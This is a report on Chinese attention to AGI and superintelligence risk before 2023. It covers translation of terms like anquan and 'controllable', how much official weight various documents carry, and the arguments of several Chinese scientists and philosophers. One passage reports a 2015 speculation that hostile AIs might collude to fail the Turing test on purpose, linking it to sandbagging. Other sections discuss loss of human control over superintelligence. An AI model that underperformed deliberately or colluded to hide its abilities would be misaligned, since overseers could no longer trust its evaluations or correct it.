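# Chinese scientific attention to AGI and superintelligence risk before 2023

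## How to recognise attention to AGI risk in Chinese sources

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in all or nearly all areas of intelligence. Some scientists and philosophers worry that people could lose control of such systems, so that nobody could correct, stop or direct them. They consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

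Chinese scientists and officials have publicly warned about the risks of AGI and superintelligence since 2023. This report examines how much they had said and done before 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The cut-off excludes anything that ChatGPT's release might have prompted.

When the work was done matters more than when it was published. Zeng and Sun published their survey of Chinese opinion, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, in March 2023, but they collected the answers between May and July 2021, so the answers belong to the period before 2023. The commentary is harder to date, since Zeng and Sun remark in their foreword that terms like "Strong AI" were less familiar in 2021 than when the survey was released.

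### Strong AI, AGI and superintelligence

Before 2023, the usual Chinese term for AI at or above human level was 强人工智能, "strong AI". Its opposite is 弱人工智能, "weak AI", which handles one kind of task. Authors roughly agree on this distinction but otherwise use the terms differently.

Wang (2015), in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), a column by an AI researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, uses "strong AI" to mean the point at which a machine's IQ passes a human's. Zeng and Sun use the term to cover both AGI, which they define as AI that adapts to its surroundings and reaches human level in every respect, and superintelligence, which they define as AGI that has surpassed humans in every respect. Their definitions don't mention consciousness, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make it central in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper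 from Peking University. They put "AGI" in brackets after 强人工智能 (strong AI), as if the two were the same, and add that AGI "emphasises the existence of consciousness" (强调意识的存在), along with values and a worldview.

The definition of strong AI matters most when an author denies that strong AI is possible. In Wang's usage, the denial means that machines will never outperform people. In Liu and colleagues' usage, it might mean only that machines will never be conscious, which is little reassurance because an unconscious machine might still be able to outplan its operators. Even a careful definition doesn't settle the matter, because readers bring their own. Some of Zeng and Sun's respondents rejected strong AI because they held that machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, although nobody had asked them about either.

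The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also refer to AI below human level. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and concluded that "general AI" is the better translation. In those documents, the term covers the search for more broadly capable AI, whether the result is below, at or above human level. In June 2021, for example, Alibaba's research academy announced a large model and said it aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model. The announcement is good evidence that the academy wanted to build broad AI, but it doesn't show any worry about the risks.

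The standard term for superintelligence is 超级智能, but Wang uses 超级人工智能 and Liu and colleagues use 超级AI. Terms for "existential risk" were even less standardised. *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), by the historian of science Wang Yanyu (2020), calls the danger "strong AI risk" and classes it as a major future risk. Yao and Zhang (2024) use a dedicated phrase, 生存性风险, in *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Even after that, Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, found scholars divided over whether to call the risk "existential", "ontological" or "catastrophic". A keyword search for any one of these terms will therefore miss relevant sources, and an empty result is very weak evidence that the risk was ignored.

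### Anquan, and what "controllable" controls

The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack), and English translations handle it differently. DigiChina's 2019 translation of a set of national AI principles uses both words, separated by a slash. CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* mostly uses "safety", although the Chinese authors' own English title uses "security". For a draft AI law, CSET's translator chose between the two case by case. Liu and colleagues chose "security" for a paper about machines escaping human control, so an English reader who searches for "AI safety" may miss it.

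It is at least as easy to make the reverse mistake and read *anquan* as a reference to AGI risk when it means something else. A draft 2022 guide for a national research programme on cyberspace, *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*, calls for work on *anquan* in machine learning, but the dangers it lists are data leaks, model tampering and model theft, none of which concerns AGI. *Anquan* can also mean political security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, which list 31 main risks and put violations of "core socialist values" at the top. China Media Project was arguing against Western analysts who see Chinese and international ideas of AI safety converging, but its caution applies equally to older texts, because the word *anquan* alone does not show which danger an author means.

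"Controllable" (可控) is worse. The clearest example is the phrase 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), whose meaning changes from one use to another.

The word "controllable" in a Chinese source does not by itself show attention to AGI or superintelligence risk. China's National Security Law of July 2015 required core information technology, critical infrastructure and important systems and data to be "secure and controllable", in order to protect the country's sovereignty over its cyberspace (Bodeen 2015). The concern here is dependence on foreigners. ITIF (2015), an American technology think tank critical of the policy, read the phrase as a device for replacing foreign suppliers with Chinese ones. Chinese drafters defined it more technically. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Review Takes Shape in China* describes draft rules in which the phrase means guarding against several distinct risks in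 products and services. The national standard *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018) sets out how to rate the controllability of products such as general-purpose computers and office software.

Four years after the law, the same four characters headed the fifth of the national AI principles that DigiChina translated. Controllability there means good engineering. Under the principle, systems should be transparent, explainable, reliable and hard to tamper with, and people should be able to audit and trace them.

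A few weeks earlier, on 31 May 2019, an industry alliance had opened Article 5 of a draft pledge with the phrase. Much of the wording is similar, including on robustness and tamper-resistance. But New America's translation (2019) has an additional sentence saying that humans should be able to supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". Here "controllable" means under human control, and the concern is a machine that its operators cannot control.

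The sentence after the heading, rather than the heading itself, usually shows which sense is meant. Even the human-control sense doesn't by itself indicate attention to AGI risk, since it also covers taking over from a faulty autopilot. A clause bears on AGI risk only if it, or the text near it, refers to much more capable systems.

In Chinese sources, "controllable" sometimes describes the development of AI rather than an AI system. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan that called for the "safe, reliable and controllable development" of the technology. In the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' English version, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), the concerns around that phrase are employment, law and social ethics, privacy and international relations. In November 2025, China Daily reported a call to keep AI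 "safe, reliable and controllable" that immediately went on to mention runaway risks to human survival. Readers who first saw the phrase in 2025 may mistakenly read that meaning into the 2017 plan.

A single paper can use the same terms in both senses. Liu and colleagues worked under a project on AI's *anquan* and 自主可控, which means technology that China itself controls. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) translates the first half, 自主, as "indigenous" or "independent" when it comes before "innovation". The paper's abstract uses the same characters in 自主意识的不可控性, the uncontrollability of an autonomous consciousness. Here 自主 describes the machine, and this autonomy is the source of the danger.

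### The institutions and the weight of their documents

A few organisations appear repeatedly in these sources. The Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) oversees the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which issued the 2019 principles. TechNode (2019) names Xue Lan as the committee's director. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs state research institutes, including the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works, and the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, where Wang Yanyu works. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is its counterpart for philosophy and the social sciences. The Chinese Academy of Engineering advises the state and commissions strategy studies, including the project that led to the paper by Liu and colleagues. The China Computer Federation is a professional society whose newsletter published a short debate on strong AI in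 2018. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute backed by the science ministry and the Beijing government.

Fewer people were involved than the list suggests, since documents from three institutions can reflect one person's persistence. Huang Tiejun wrote one side of the newsletter debate, co-authored the paper with Liu, and, as dean of BAAI, helped Zeng and Sun reach experts for their survey.

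Their texts also differ greatly in official weight. In 2018 the computer-vision professor Tan Tieniu lectured the standing committee of the national legislature on AI (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). This was about as senior an audience as a scientist can get, but the lecture was not binding. The expert committee's ethical norms of 2021 come closer to a rule. The science ministry published them, and according to the South China Morning Post their goal is to keep AI "always under the control of humans". But CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) points out that they contain no means of enforcement and no punishments. The State Council's 2017 plan carries more weight because it commits the government itself. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* notes the plan's target of an initial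 system of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessment by 2025.

From weakest to strongest, the order is roughly this:

| Kind of text | Example | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Personal essay or column | Wang, 2015 | The author |
| Journal article | Wang Yanyu, 2020 | The author, after editorial review |
| Study for a national academy | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Nobody; it is advice that an academy paid for |
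| Lecture to legislators | Tan, 2018 | Nobody, though lawmakers hear it |
| Pledge by an institute or industry body | Draft alliance pledge, 2019 | Those who choose to sign |
| Principles or norms of the national expert committee | Texts of 2019 and 2021 | Developers and users, without stated penalties |
| State Council plan | AI development plan, 2017 | Ministries and local governments |
| Law or mandatory regulation | National Security Law, 2015 | Everyone it covers, with the state behind it |

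The entries in the middle of the table are debatable. New America calls the industry alliance "pseudo-official" because a research academy under the industry ministry led the group that launched it. A finished pledge from such a body might have carried more weight than its voluntary form implies. National standards are also hard to place. The "T" in the code GB/T marks a standard as recommended, so it has to be followed only when a regulator or a buyer requires it.

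A source's weight is also separate from its relevance to AGI. The National Security Law, at the bottom of the table, has the most force, but its use of "controllable" has no link to AGI. Wang's column is almost entirely about AGI and has no force.

### Four steps, from a mention to a duty

Authority therefore needs a second measure beside it, for how far a text goes with the subject. Four steps are enough:

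1. A mention. The author names advanced AI as a possible danger and moves on.
2. A developed argument. The author explains how the harm would come about, or why it would not.
3. A research programme. People work on the problem over time, with money or staff, and produce methods or findings that others can use.
4. A duty placed on someone. A text obliges an identifiable party to do something, or refrain from it, because of the danger.

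In DigiChina's translation (2019), an *AI Security White Paper* from a government-linked think tank opens its section on what *anquan* means for AI with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Citing such famous names counts only as a mention, the lowest level of attention, unless reasoning follows.

Sceptics count at the second step, because a researcher who rebuts a danger has paid attention to it. Leaving them out would make the Chinese discussion look smaller and more alarmed than it was. Wang, for example, asks in his title whether the singularity, the moment when machines overtake people, is a scientific theory or junk science. Mo (2018), in *强人工智能与弱人工智能的伦理问题思考* ("Reflections on the ethics of strong and weak AI"), takes a middle position, calling for equal attention to the weak AI already in use and the strong AI that may come.

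People confuse the second and third steps most often, because papers often end by calling for research. A call for a research programme doesn't count as a programme. Wang Yanyu's subtitle, for example, describes AI risk as a field that urgently needs opening up. That is a developed argument, and also decent evidence that in August 2020 at least one specialist did not yet see a field there.

At the fourth step, where a text imposes a duty, the strength of that duty depends on who must follow it and what happens if they don't. The 2021 norms give people the right to stop an AI system at any time, which places a kind of duty on whoever builds the system. This duty applies to AI in general and carries no penalty. A text can also reach this step without the others, since officials can impose a duty without publishing any argument for it.

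### What is missing

Some of the record is inaccessible, and some kinds of source survive better than others. Much Chinese discussion happens on WeChat, the messaging and publishing app, where outsiders can't read private groups and posts can disappear. Wang wrote his column because a translated American essay on superintelligence had spread widely there in February 2015. His rebuttal is still on his university web page, but most of the responses from the essay's readers are gone.

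Scholarly journals are a smaller problem. Many Chinese journals sit behind subscription databases, and foreign readers can often see no more than an abstract, as with Mo's article. *人工智能的极限与未来* (2018) ("The limits and future of AI") appeared in a journal of the philosophy of science, but the author's university page lists its title and date without the text. Most advice that scientists give officials in private never becomes public, though Tan's lecture did.

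Because of these gaps, a researcher is far more likely to miss a mention or an argument than a research programme or a duty. A programme leaves a trail of grants, papers and job titles, and a duty generally has to be public before anyone can obey it. It is therefore risky to write that nobody in China had argued something before 2023, and much safer to write that no public rule required it.

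## First warnings and AI researchers' replies, 1999 to 2018

The earliest known Chinese warning that bears on AGI came from a historian who was first worried about physics and biology. In 1999 Liu Yidong, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, coined the term 致毁知识 ("knowledge that causes destruction") for the core principles and techniques that someone could use to make weapons of annihilation or cause some other devastating disaster. Liu Yidong (2020), looking back on 22 years of this work in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risks and the crisis of human security"), gives nuclear fission, chain reactions, recombinant DNA and gene editing as examples. The definition depends on how much damage military or malicious use could do, regardless of whether the knowledge also does good.

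### Liu Yidong's mechanism

Liu Yidong rests his case on four premises:

1. The good and bad effects of advanced technology don't cancel out. Nuclear medicine, however useful, can't make up for a nuclear war.
2. Scientific knowledge only accumulates. Governments can scrap warheads, but they can't scrap the knowledge of how to make them.
3. People tend to apply what they know, and the more destructive the knowledge, the more pressure states feel to use it before a rival does.
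4. Research feeds itself and never reaches a natural stopping point, because curiosity, the race to publish first, competition and capital all drive it on.

Liu Yidong then asks whether a society can keep producing knowledge while blocking the growth and spread of the destructive kind. He answers no, at least while developed countries tie science to the market as they do now, and gives 26 reasons. He therefore thinks the stock of dangerous knowledge grows every year, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises with it. To illustrate the risk with a calculation that isn't his, if that chance were never below 1%, the odds of getting through a century without a catastrophe would be at most about 37%.

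He also argues that banning dangerous research early is impractical. While a line of research is new enough to stop, nobody can tell that it will lead to something terrible, and by the time people can tell, too much other work depends on it. Governments won't agree to a ban wide enough to be effective, and although they might agree to a narrow one, some dangerous research would get around it.

The premise about accumulation is hard to dispute. The premise about good and bad effects looks weaker, because some new knowledge reduces the danger from old knowledge. Liu Yidong says that new medicines could never make up for a plague started with a genetic weapon. This is true once the plague has killed people, but much less clearly so if a good vaccine might have prevented it.

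AI came into the argument in 2002, when Liu Yidong published a two-part paper on the loss of control over the growth of knowledge. Wang Yanyu credits the paper with the claims that AI could endanger people before it surpasses human intelligence across the board, and that AI could itself produce knowledge that causes destruction. Together, these claims describe a danger that doesn't require superintelligence. A machine that can find a new pathogen or weapon design is dangerous even if it can do nothing else, because nobody can take the discovery back and somebody will probably use it. Society could lose control of its stock of knowledge in this way even if the machine always follows instructions.

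By 2020 Wang Yanyu could cite some examples of this narrow kind of ability, including programs that search for new chemical reactions and an AI method, presented at a US Department of Energy meeting in 2018, that had found nearly 6,000 unknown viruses. Finding a virus is a long way from making a weapon of it, but these systems were nowhere near human-level intelligence, which was the point of the 2002 claim. Wang Yanyu traces a third idea, that machines might do harm by outwitting people strategically, back no further than a 2019 paper, so it would be wrong to attribute it to Liu Yidong's early work.

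The 1999 date comes from Liu Yidong himself, who gave it two decades later. Wang Yanyu isn't an independent witness, since the two men worked at the same institute, on the same grant, and published these accounts in the same issue of the same journal. But the 2002 paper appeared in a national philosophy-of-science journal, where anyone could have read it.

Few people seem to have taken it up. Liu Yidong complained in 2020 that, apart from a handful of policy commentaries, hardly anyone in China made major technological risk their main subject. As a pioneer, Liu had some reason to describe his field as empty, but others had a similar impression of neighbouring fields. According to a 2017 commentary in Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai, the philosophy of AI had "yet to truly catch on in China".

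Liu Yidong coined his term three years before the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk". He later praised Bostrom's definitions but found the work too shallow on causes. He objected that a 2017 report from Bostrom's team named pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as the most urgent dangers without examining what was wrong with the Western model of growth, which he blamed for such dangers.

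By 2020 his proposals had become severe. He wanted scientists in high-risk fields, including strong AI, to hold a licence that an authority could revoke, and he wanted anyone who broke the rules banned for life from research in the field. He also thought that development of the riskiest technologies should slow down or pause, since humanity has a long future and can wait a few decades. The AI researchers who joined the debate after 2014 were mostly responding to other people, and hardly any of them wanted such measures.

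### How the foreign debate arrived

In June 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told an American comedy programme that robots could well become cleverer than people, and that AI might be a real danger in the not too distant future. Science and Technology Daily (2014), the science ministry's newspaper, mentioned the remark within days, on a page about where the "evolution" of robots had got stuck. It commented only that Hawking brought to mind films in which robots rule the world.

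In the first months of 2015, CITIC Press published the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could, without malice, pursue goals that leave no room for them. That February, a translated essay by the American blogger Tim Urban spread on WeChat. The translation came out only a month after the original, with a title describing it as the strongest argument yet that AI would reach the singularity. Urban concluded, as Wang reports it, that the arrival of a superintelligence would be like an all-powerful god coming down to earth, and that people would then care only about whether the god was kind. The essay was free to read on a phone and probably reached many more readers than the book. It also provoked the longest reply from a researcher.

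Chinese readers could also find one of the more technical foreign arguments, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on AI as a factor in global risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the control of advanced AI, hosts a Chinese translation, but it is undated, so it is unclear when it became available. Yudkowsky warns against imagining machine minds as human ones. He argues that the only capable minds our ancestors dealt with were human and had roughly the same emotions, so people now expect those emotions wherever they see intelligence. Much of the Chinese argument over the next three years was about this expectation.

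In April 2015 the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2015) published a long feature, *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗?*, on whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, voiced the main concerns. His timeline was close to Bostrom's. He said that getting from weak to strong AI might take decades, but that forecasts for the step from strong AI to superintelligence ranged from two to thirty years. If people lost control of AI, he said, they would start to lose it with strong AI and would have lost it completely by the time AI became superintelligent.

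Jiang, who had just helped to translate an anthology of science fiction, also offered ideas of his own in a newspaper in 2015. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had limited intelligence, he noted, because a body of limited size holds a computer of limited size, but a machine on the internet has no such limit. It wouldn't need a body either, since it could order parts and have somebody assemble them. If AIs ever turned against people, he expected them to agree among themselves to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, so as not to put anybody on guard. AI researchers now call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging" and check for it.

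AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, three games to none, in May 2017. Go has great prestige in China, and Ke Jie's defeat gave the subject an urgency that Hawking's remarks hadn't. At a round table that Wen Hui Bao (2017) printed that July, *人工智能:边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* ("AI: sprint for originality while ethics applies the brakes"), the scholar Yu Hai placed AlphaGo in a line of blows to human pride that ran from Copernicus through Marx to Freud. This comparison was about pride rather than safety, and Yu added that what AI could do was still quite limited.

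Hawking addressed a Beijing technology conference by video in April 2017. The Intellectual (2017), a science platform founded by three Chinese scholars, published the English text with a Chinese translation as *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech"). Hawking argued that a computer can in principle do anything a biological brain does, so it could match human intelligence and then exceed it. It might then redesign itself faster and faster, and people, who evolve slowly, couldn't keep up. The long-term concern, he said, was losing control of superintelligent systems that don't act as people wish. He said existing tools for steering AI, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), were not enough to solve this, and he asked for research on what he called the control problem.

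Hawking had explained the issue very clearly for a general audience, but none of the eight questions that Chinese participants asked him afterwards was about superintelligence. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor, asked how to restrain the internet giants that hold everyone's data. Zhang Ya-Qin, then president of the search company Baidu, asked what would follow data-driven computing as a way of understanding the world. Others asked about the quantum nature of the soul, messages to aliens and which books to read. The question closest to the subject came from Hu Haiquan, a musician and investor, who asked whether some home-grown disaster might wipe out humanity. Hawking named overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, but not AI.

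### Arguments against worrying

By then, AI researchers in China and Chinese researchers abroad were replying regularly, though not always to the same claim. *人工智能的五大派* ("The five schools of AI"), an essay reprinted in Science & Technology Review in 2015, attributes much of the dispute to people talking past each other. Some experts thought AI already existed and would only develop further along the same lines, while others thought real AI had yet to arrive and would change everything when it did. The essay also separates the question of how to build a machine that can do all intellectual work from the question of whether anyone should. Most of the researchers' replies address whether such a machine is possible or near, but not whether it should be built.

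In June 2015, William Wang argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine that the singularity isn't science. He said it didn't meet the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a theory, which is an explanation of nature that draws together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Its promoters, he said, had offered no mathematical statement, proof, measurable quantity or repeatable experiment. He added that the idea had led to no useful technology in the ten years since the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*.

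Wang's demand for repeatable experiments is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with machines in 2045, but it is a weak reply to the warning. No claim about a machine that nobody has built yet can meet that demand, including Wang's own conclusion that there was "completely no need to worry" (完全没必要担心).

**Wang and Zhu objected that the people raising the alarm didn't work on AI.** Wang described Urban as a politics graduate with a promotional blog. He searched the paper library of the main international AI association for Kurzweil's name and found nothing. He also disputed Kurzweil's claims to have invented speech technologies and pointed out that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity pills to his followers. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher then at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a similar complaint in a long 2017 essay. He wrote that friends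 and relatives kept sending him sensational headlines on WeChat, and that the media kept turning for predictions of the end of humanity to a physicist who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and had never studied AI.

Zhu had a point about the coverage, but Hawking told his Beijing audience that many AI experts had signed the open letter of January 2015, which asked for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that was five months before Wang's article. Most of Zhu's essay goes beyond dismissal and sets out a programme for building machines that understand the world with little data. One of the six fields he divides AI into is "games and ethics", which includes how machines might acquire human values. He later moved to Beijing to run an institute for general AI.

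**Nearly everyone argued that existing systems were far too weak.** Wang cited speech recognition that failed on children, old people and strong accents, and poor translation from Chinese into English. He said deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had achieved no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. Asked whether robots could exterminate humanity, he repeated a joke by the computer scientist Justine Cassell that people could just wait twenty minutes for the robots' batteries to run out.

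Deng Zhidong (2016), a Tsinghua University computer scientist, set out a more careful version in *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* ("The era of 'weak AI plus' has arrived"), just after the match with Lee Sedol. He divided AI into perception, cognition and creativity. Machines had come close to people in perceptual tasks such as recognising objects, but researchers were still struggling towards human-like cognition. Creativity, which he took to require sudden insight, was further off. He concluded that the singularity had not arrived. Wei Hui, one of the scientists at the 2017 round table, thought that people badly underestimated human intelligence and discovered its complexity only when they tried to simulate it.

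These descriptions of the technology were accurate, but they are a reason not to worry only if progress stays slow, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine months after Wang's article. Hawking wanted research on control to start before dangerous machines existed, and did not claim that the machines of 2017 were dangerous. The argument also has no bearing on Liu Yidong's 2002 claim, which was about machines less intelligent than humans and which none of these researchers addressed.

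**A program can't go beyond its programming.** In the 2015 *Wen Hui Bao* feature, Li Jie, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, accepted that machines learn, but said they do so within the program someone wrote for them. Li said they might replace knowledge but would never have inspiration, because nobody can code it. Liu Liyuan, the journalist who wrote the feature, added that people learn a great deal by moving about and dealing with one another, and can't put most of it into explicit rules for a computer. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student with a computing background, said that human decisions also depend on emotion and will, which are hard to reduce to an algorithm. Liu didn't expect copying the brain to overcome these limits soon, because it has about 100 billion neurons and scientists didn't yet understand the nematode worm, which has 302.

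Jiang replied that no theorem forbids a creation from surpassing its creator, just as children can surpass their parents. He also proposed a sort of test, based on a board-game program on his computer. The program had been beating him until he found a Ming dynasty opening that was missing from its online database, after which his win rate rose from under 20% to 70%. Jiang said it would be frightening if the program, after losing repeatedly, made itself a new rule to learn from whoever was beating it. Three years later, Tan told legislators about AlphaZero, which had taught itself Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero doesn't quite pass Jiang's test, because people designed its learning procedure, but it didn't rely on a database of human games, so he could not have exploited a gap in one.

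Chen doubted that machines would catch up soon, but he was still worried. He said that if a machine absorbed human knowledge, it would also absorb many conflicting values, and nobody could control which ones it formed. This concern is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

**Nobody knows how to make a machine conscious.** At a public forum run by SELF格致论道 (2018), a lecture series of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an audience member asked whether the internet might become self-aware if it grew complex enough. Liu Feng, who studied the internet as a brain-like system, replied that European scientists had already wired large numbers of simulated neurons together without producing consciousness. He said there was no path to it while the basic science remained unsolved, so some of the fears were groundless. Yudkowsky's warning about human-like minds applies here, because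 even if Liu was right about consciousness, as he may well have been, a system can pursue a goal effectively and resist interference with it without feeling anything. Philosophers including Zhao Tingyang discussed machine consciousness at greater length from 2018.

In his lecture to the legislators in the autumn of 2018, Tan warned that **alarm and hype both damage the field**. He divided opinion into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", which believed that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and might set off a third world war. The popular misconceptions he listed included the beliefs that AI was about to surpass people completely and that robots would rule the world within thirty years, with humans as their slaves. He said such ideas would hurt the development of AI, as would the opposite mistake of expecting general AI very soon. He blamed several past slumps in the field on unrealistic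 goals.

Tan took risk seriously and asked for laws and systematic study of AI's social effects. But the one document he cited alongside the devil camp was a 2018 report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on how people might use AI maliciously. He included "loss of control over security" in a list of social problems without explaining it. The legislators heard a good deal about privacy, bias and driverless cars, but machines escaping human control came up mainly as a public misconception.

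Tan also told them that human-level intelligence in machines was the "grand ultimate goal of AI", and that the move from specialised to general AI, which he equated with strong AI, was an inevitable trend. But he didn't discuss what might happen once general AI arrived, perhaps because he thought it was a long way off.

### Zhou Zhihua's case for leaving strong AI alone

In January 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, had disagreed about the goal in a short essay for the China Computer Federation's newsletter, *关于强人工智能* ("On strong AI").

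Zhou first distinguishes weak AI from strong AI. Research on weak AI borrows from intelligent behaviour to make better tools. Strong AI would be an artefact that matches or exceeds human intelligence, has a mind and consciousness, and acts on its own intentions. All the successes that had excited or frightened the public came from weak AI. He argues that mainstream researchers had never been working towards strong AI, that further progress with existing techniques wouldn't automatically produce it, and that even somebody who wanted to build it wouldn't know where to start.

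Up to this point, Zhou's argument resembles William Wang's, though it is milder in tone. But Zhou goes on to argue that researchers shouldn't pursue strong AI even if it is possible. He reasons that a being with its own will and superior abilities would have no reason to keep serving people, and that human survival would be at stake. He concludes that serious researchers who really believe they could build strong AI shouldn't try.

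In the essay, Zhou dismisses the forecast that current research is leading humanity towards strong AI. He also warns against strong AI as a goal, and few prominent Chinese AI researchers had gone that far in print. These positions are consistent, because he could believe both that nobody was building strong AI and that nobody should. Quoting only one of them would make him look like just a sceptic or just an alarmist.

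Under Zhou's advice, a laboratory improving machine translation can carry on, while one that sets out to create a conscious machine of human ability should stop. The weakness is that he gives no advice to a laboratory that keeps making its systems more general, without any interest in consciousness, and ends up with one that can outplan its operators. That work isn't strong AI by his definition, so his ban doesn't cover it, and he has told the public not to worry about weak AI turning into strong AI.

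There was already evidence in 2018 that this third kind of laboratory existed. Tan's lecture mentions that DeepMind aimed to create general AI and that Microsoft had opened a general AI laboratory in July 2017 with more than 100 scientists. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence had co-hosted a large conference in Beijing in May 2017 with a panel on how to reach general AI. According to the transcript in 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战:大数据+深度学习能走向通用AI吗?* (2017), the chair asked whether deep learning driven by big data would lead to general AI or whether the field needed another approach, and the panel included the research head of the internet security company 360 and the founder of a speech-recognition firm. Zhou could reply that general AI in this sense isn't what he means by strong AI. His claim about the mainstream would then stand, but his warning would have applied to hardly anyone.

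Liu Yidong's work suggests another difficulty with Zhou's call for voluntary restraint by serious researchers. Liu had long argued that ethical restraint fails in science because it can't bind every laboratory in the world, and a discovery needs to happen only once. If all serious researchers complied with Zhou's request, only less serious ones would still be working on strong AI, and nobody careful would be studying how to control it. Zhou's essay makes a moral demand of his colleagues, but it sets up no research on the danger, and he had no authority to impose a rule.

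### Huang Tiejun's case for building it

Huang Tiejun, the Peking University computer scientist who had also sat on the 2017 panel, wrote the reply in the newsletter. He agreed that strong AI would be dangerous but thought that people would and should build it anyway.

Huang had been working towards this view since at least 2015, when he wrote an essay on whether humans could make a "superbrain". According to the summary in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he found no barrier in principle to a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain, because engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in simulation. He expected to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass people. Such a machine could have components faster than neurons, run without rest, cooperate with others on any scale, and repeatedly improve its own design, which is the intelligence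 explosion that Hawking feared.

This gave Huang an answer to the claim that nobody knows where to start. A researcher copying the brain doesn't first need a theory of consciousness, just as someone copying a clock doesn't need to understand timekeeping. The researcher would still have to copy the brain closely enough, and the example of the worm with 302 neurons suggests that this was hard in 2015. But that is an engineering difficulty, and Huang believed that exponential progress would overcome it.

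He wanted the machine because he hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity might outgrow its physical limits and join in the superbrain's further evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether "angels or devils" would turn up. His hope is partly reasonable, since spite and jealousy probably come from human evolution and a machine might lack them, but it might also lack affection for people. Bostrom's argument applies even to a machine without spite if its goals differ from ours, and being broad-minded would not prevent that difference.

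Although Zhou and Huang reached different conclusions, both thought that strong AI could threaten humanity, and neither trusted it to remain a servant. They disagreed about whether anyone could build it, and about whether it would be a loss if people merged with their machines or gave way to them. Research could settle the first question but not the second. If Huang was right that strong AI could be built, Zhou's abstention would work only if everyone else, including Huang, also abstained.

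Huang worked on the danger himself, co-writing a 2021 paper with Liu and colleagues on technical defences against AGI. The paper recommends strict limits on an AGI's basic values.

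## Philosophers and historians of science on superintelligence, 2018 to 2022

In April 2018, three months after Zhou Zhihua urged his colleagues to leave strong AI alone, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang published an essay on superintelligence in the journal *哲学动态* ("Philosophical Trends"). Zhao, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was already influential in China. Jeffrey Ding, of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, soon devoted a whole issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI to the essay, under the title *The Bostrom of China?*

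The nickname is only partly accurate. Both philosophers treat superintelligence as an existential risk. But Bostrom mainly fears a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal very well, while Zhao fears one that becomes aware of itself and starts making its own rules. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of Zhao's safeguards come from this difference.

### Zhao Tingyang's route to existential risk

Zhao's title contrasts "near worries" with "distant concerns", a reference to Confucius's saying that people who don't think far ahead will soon have trouble close by.

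Ding counts four near-term worries in Zhao's work. Zhao begins by asking whether a driverless car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian who is breaking the traffic rules. According to Hou Naizhen (2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, Zhao thinks no rule will satisfy people until cars can protect both. The next worry is unemployment. If machines produce most of the wealth, people who want to work will find nothing to do, and Zhao expects their lives to lose meaning as well as income. He also worries that people will stop needing one another, and that armies will use AI weapons.

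All four leave people in charge, so people could still change the rules or ban the weapons. Zhao's distant concern, which he reaches in several steps, is that people would no longer be in charge.

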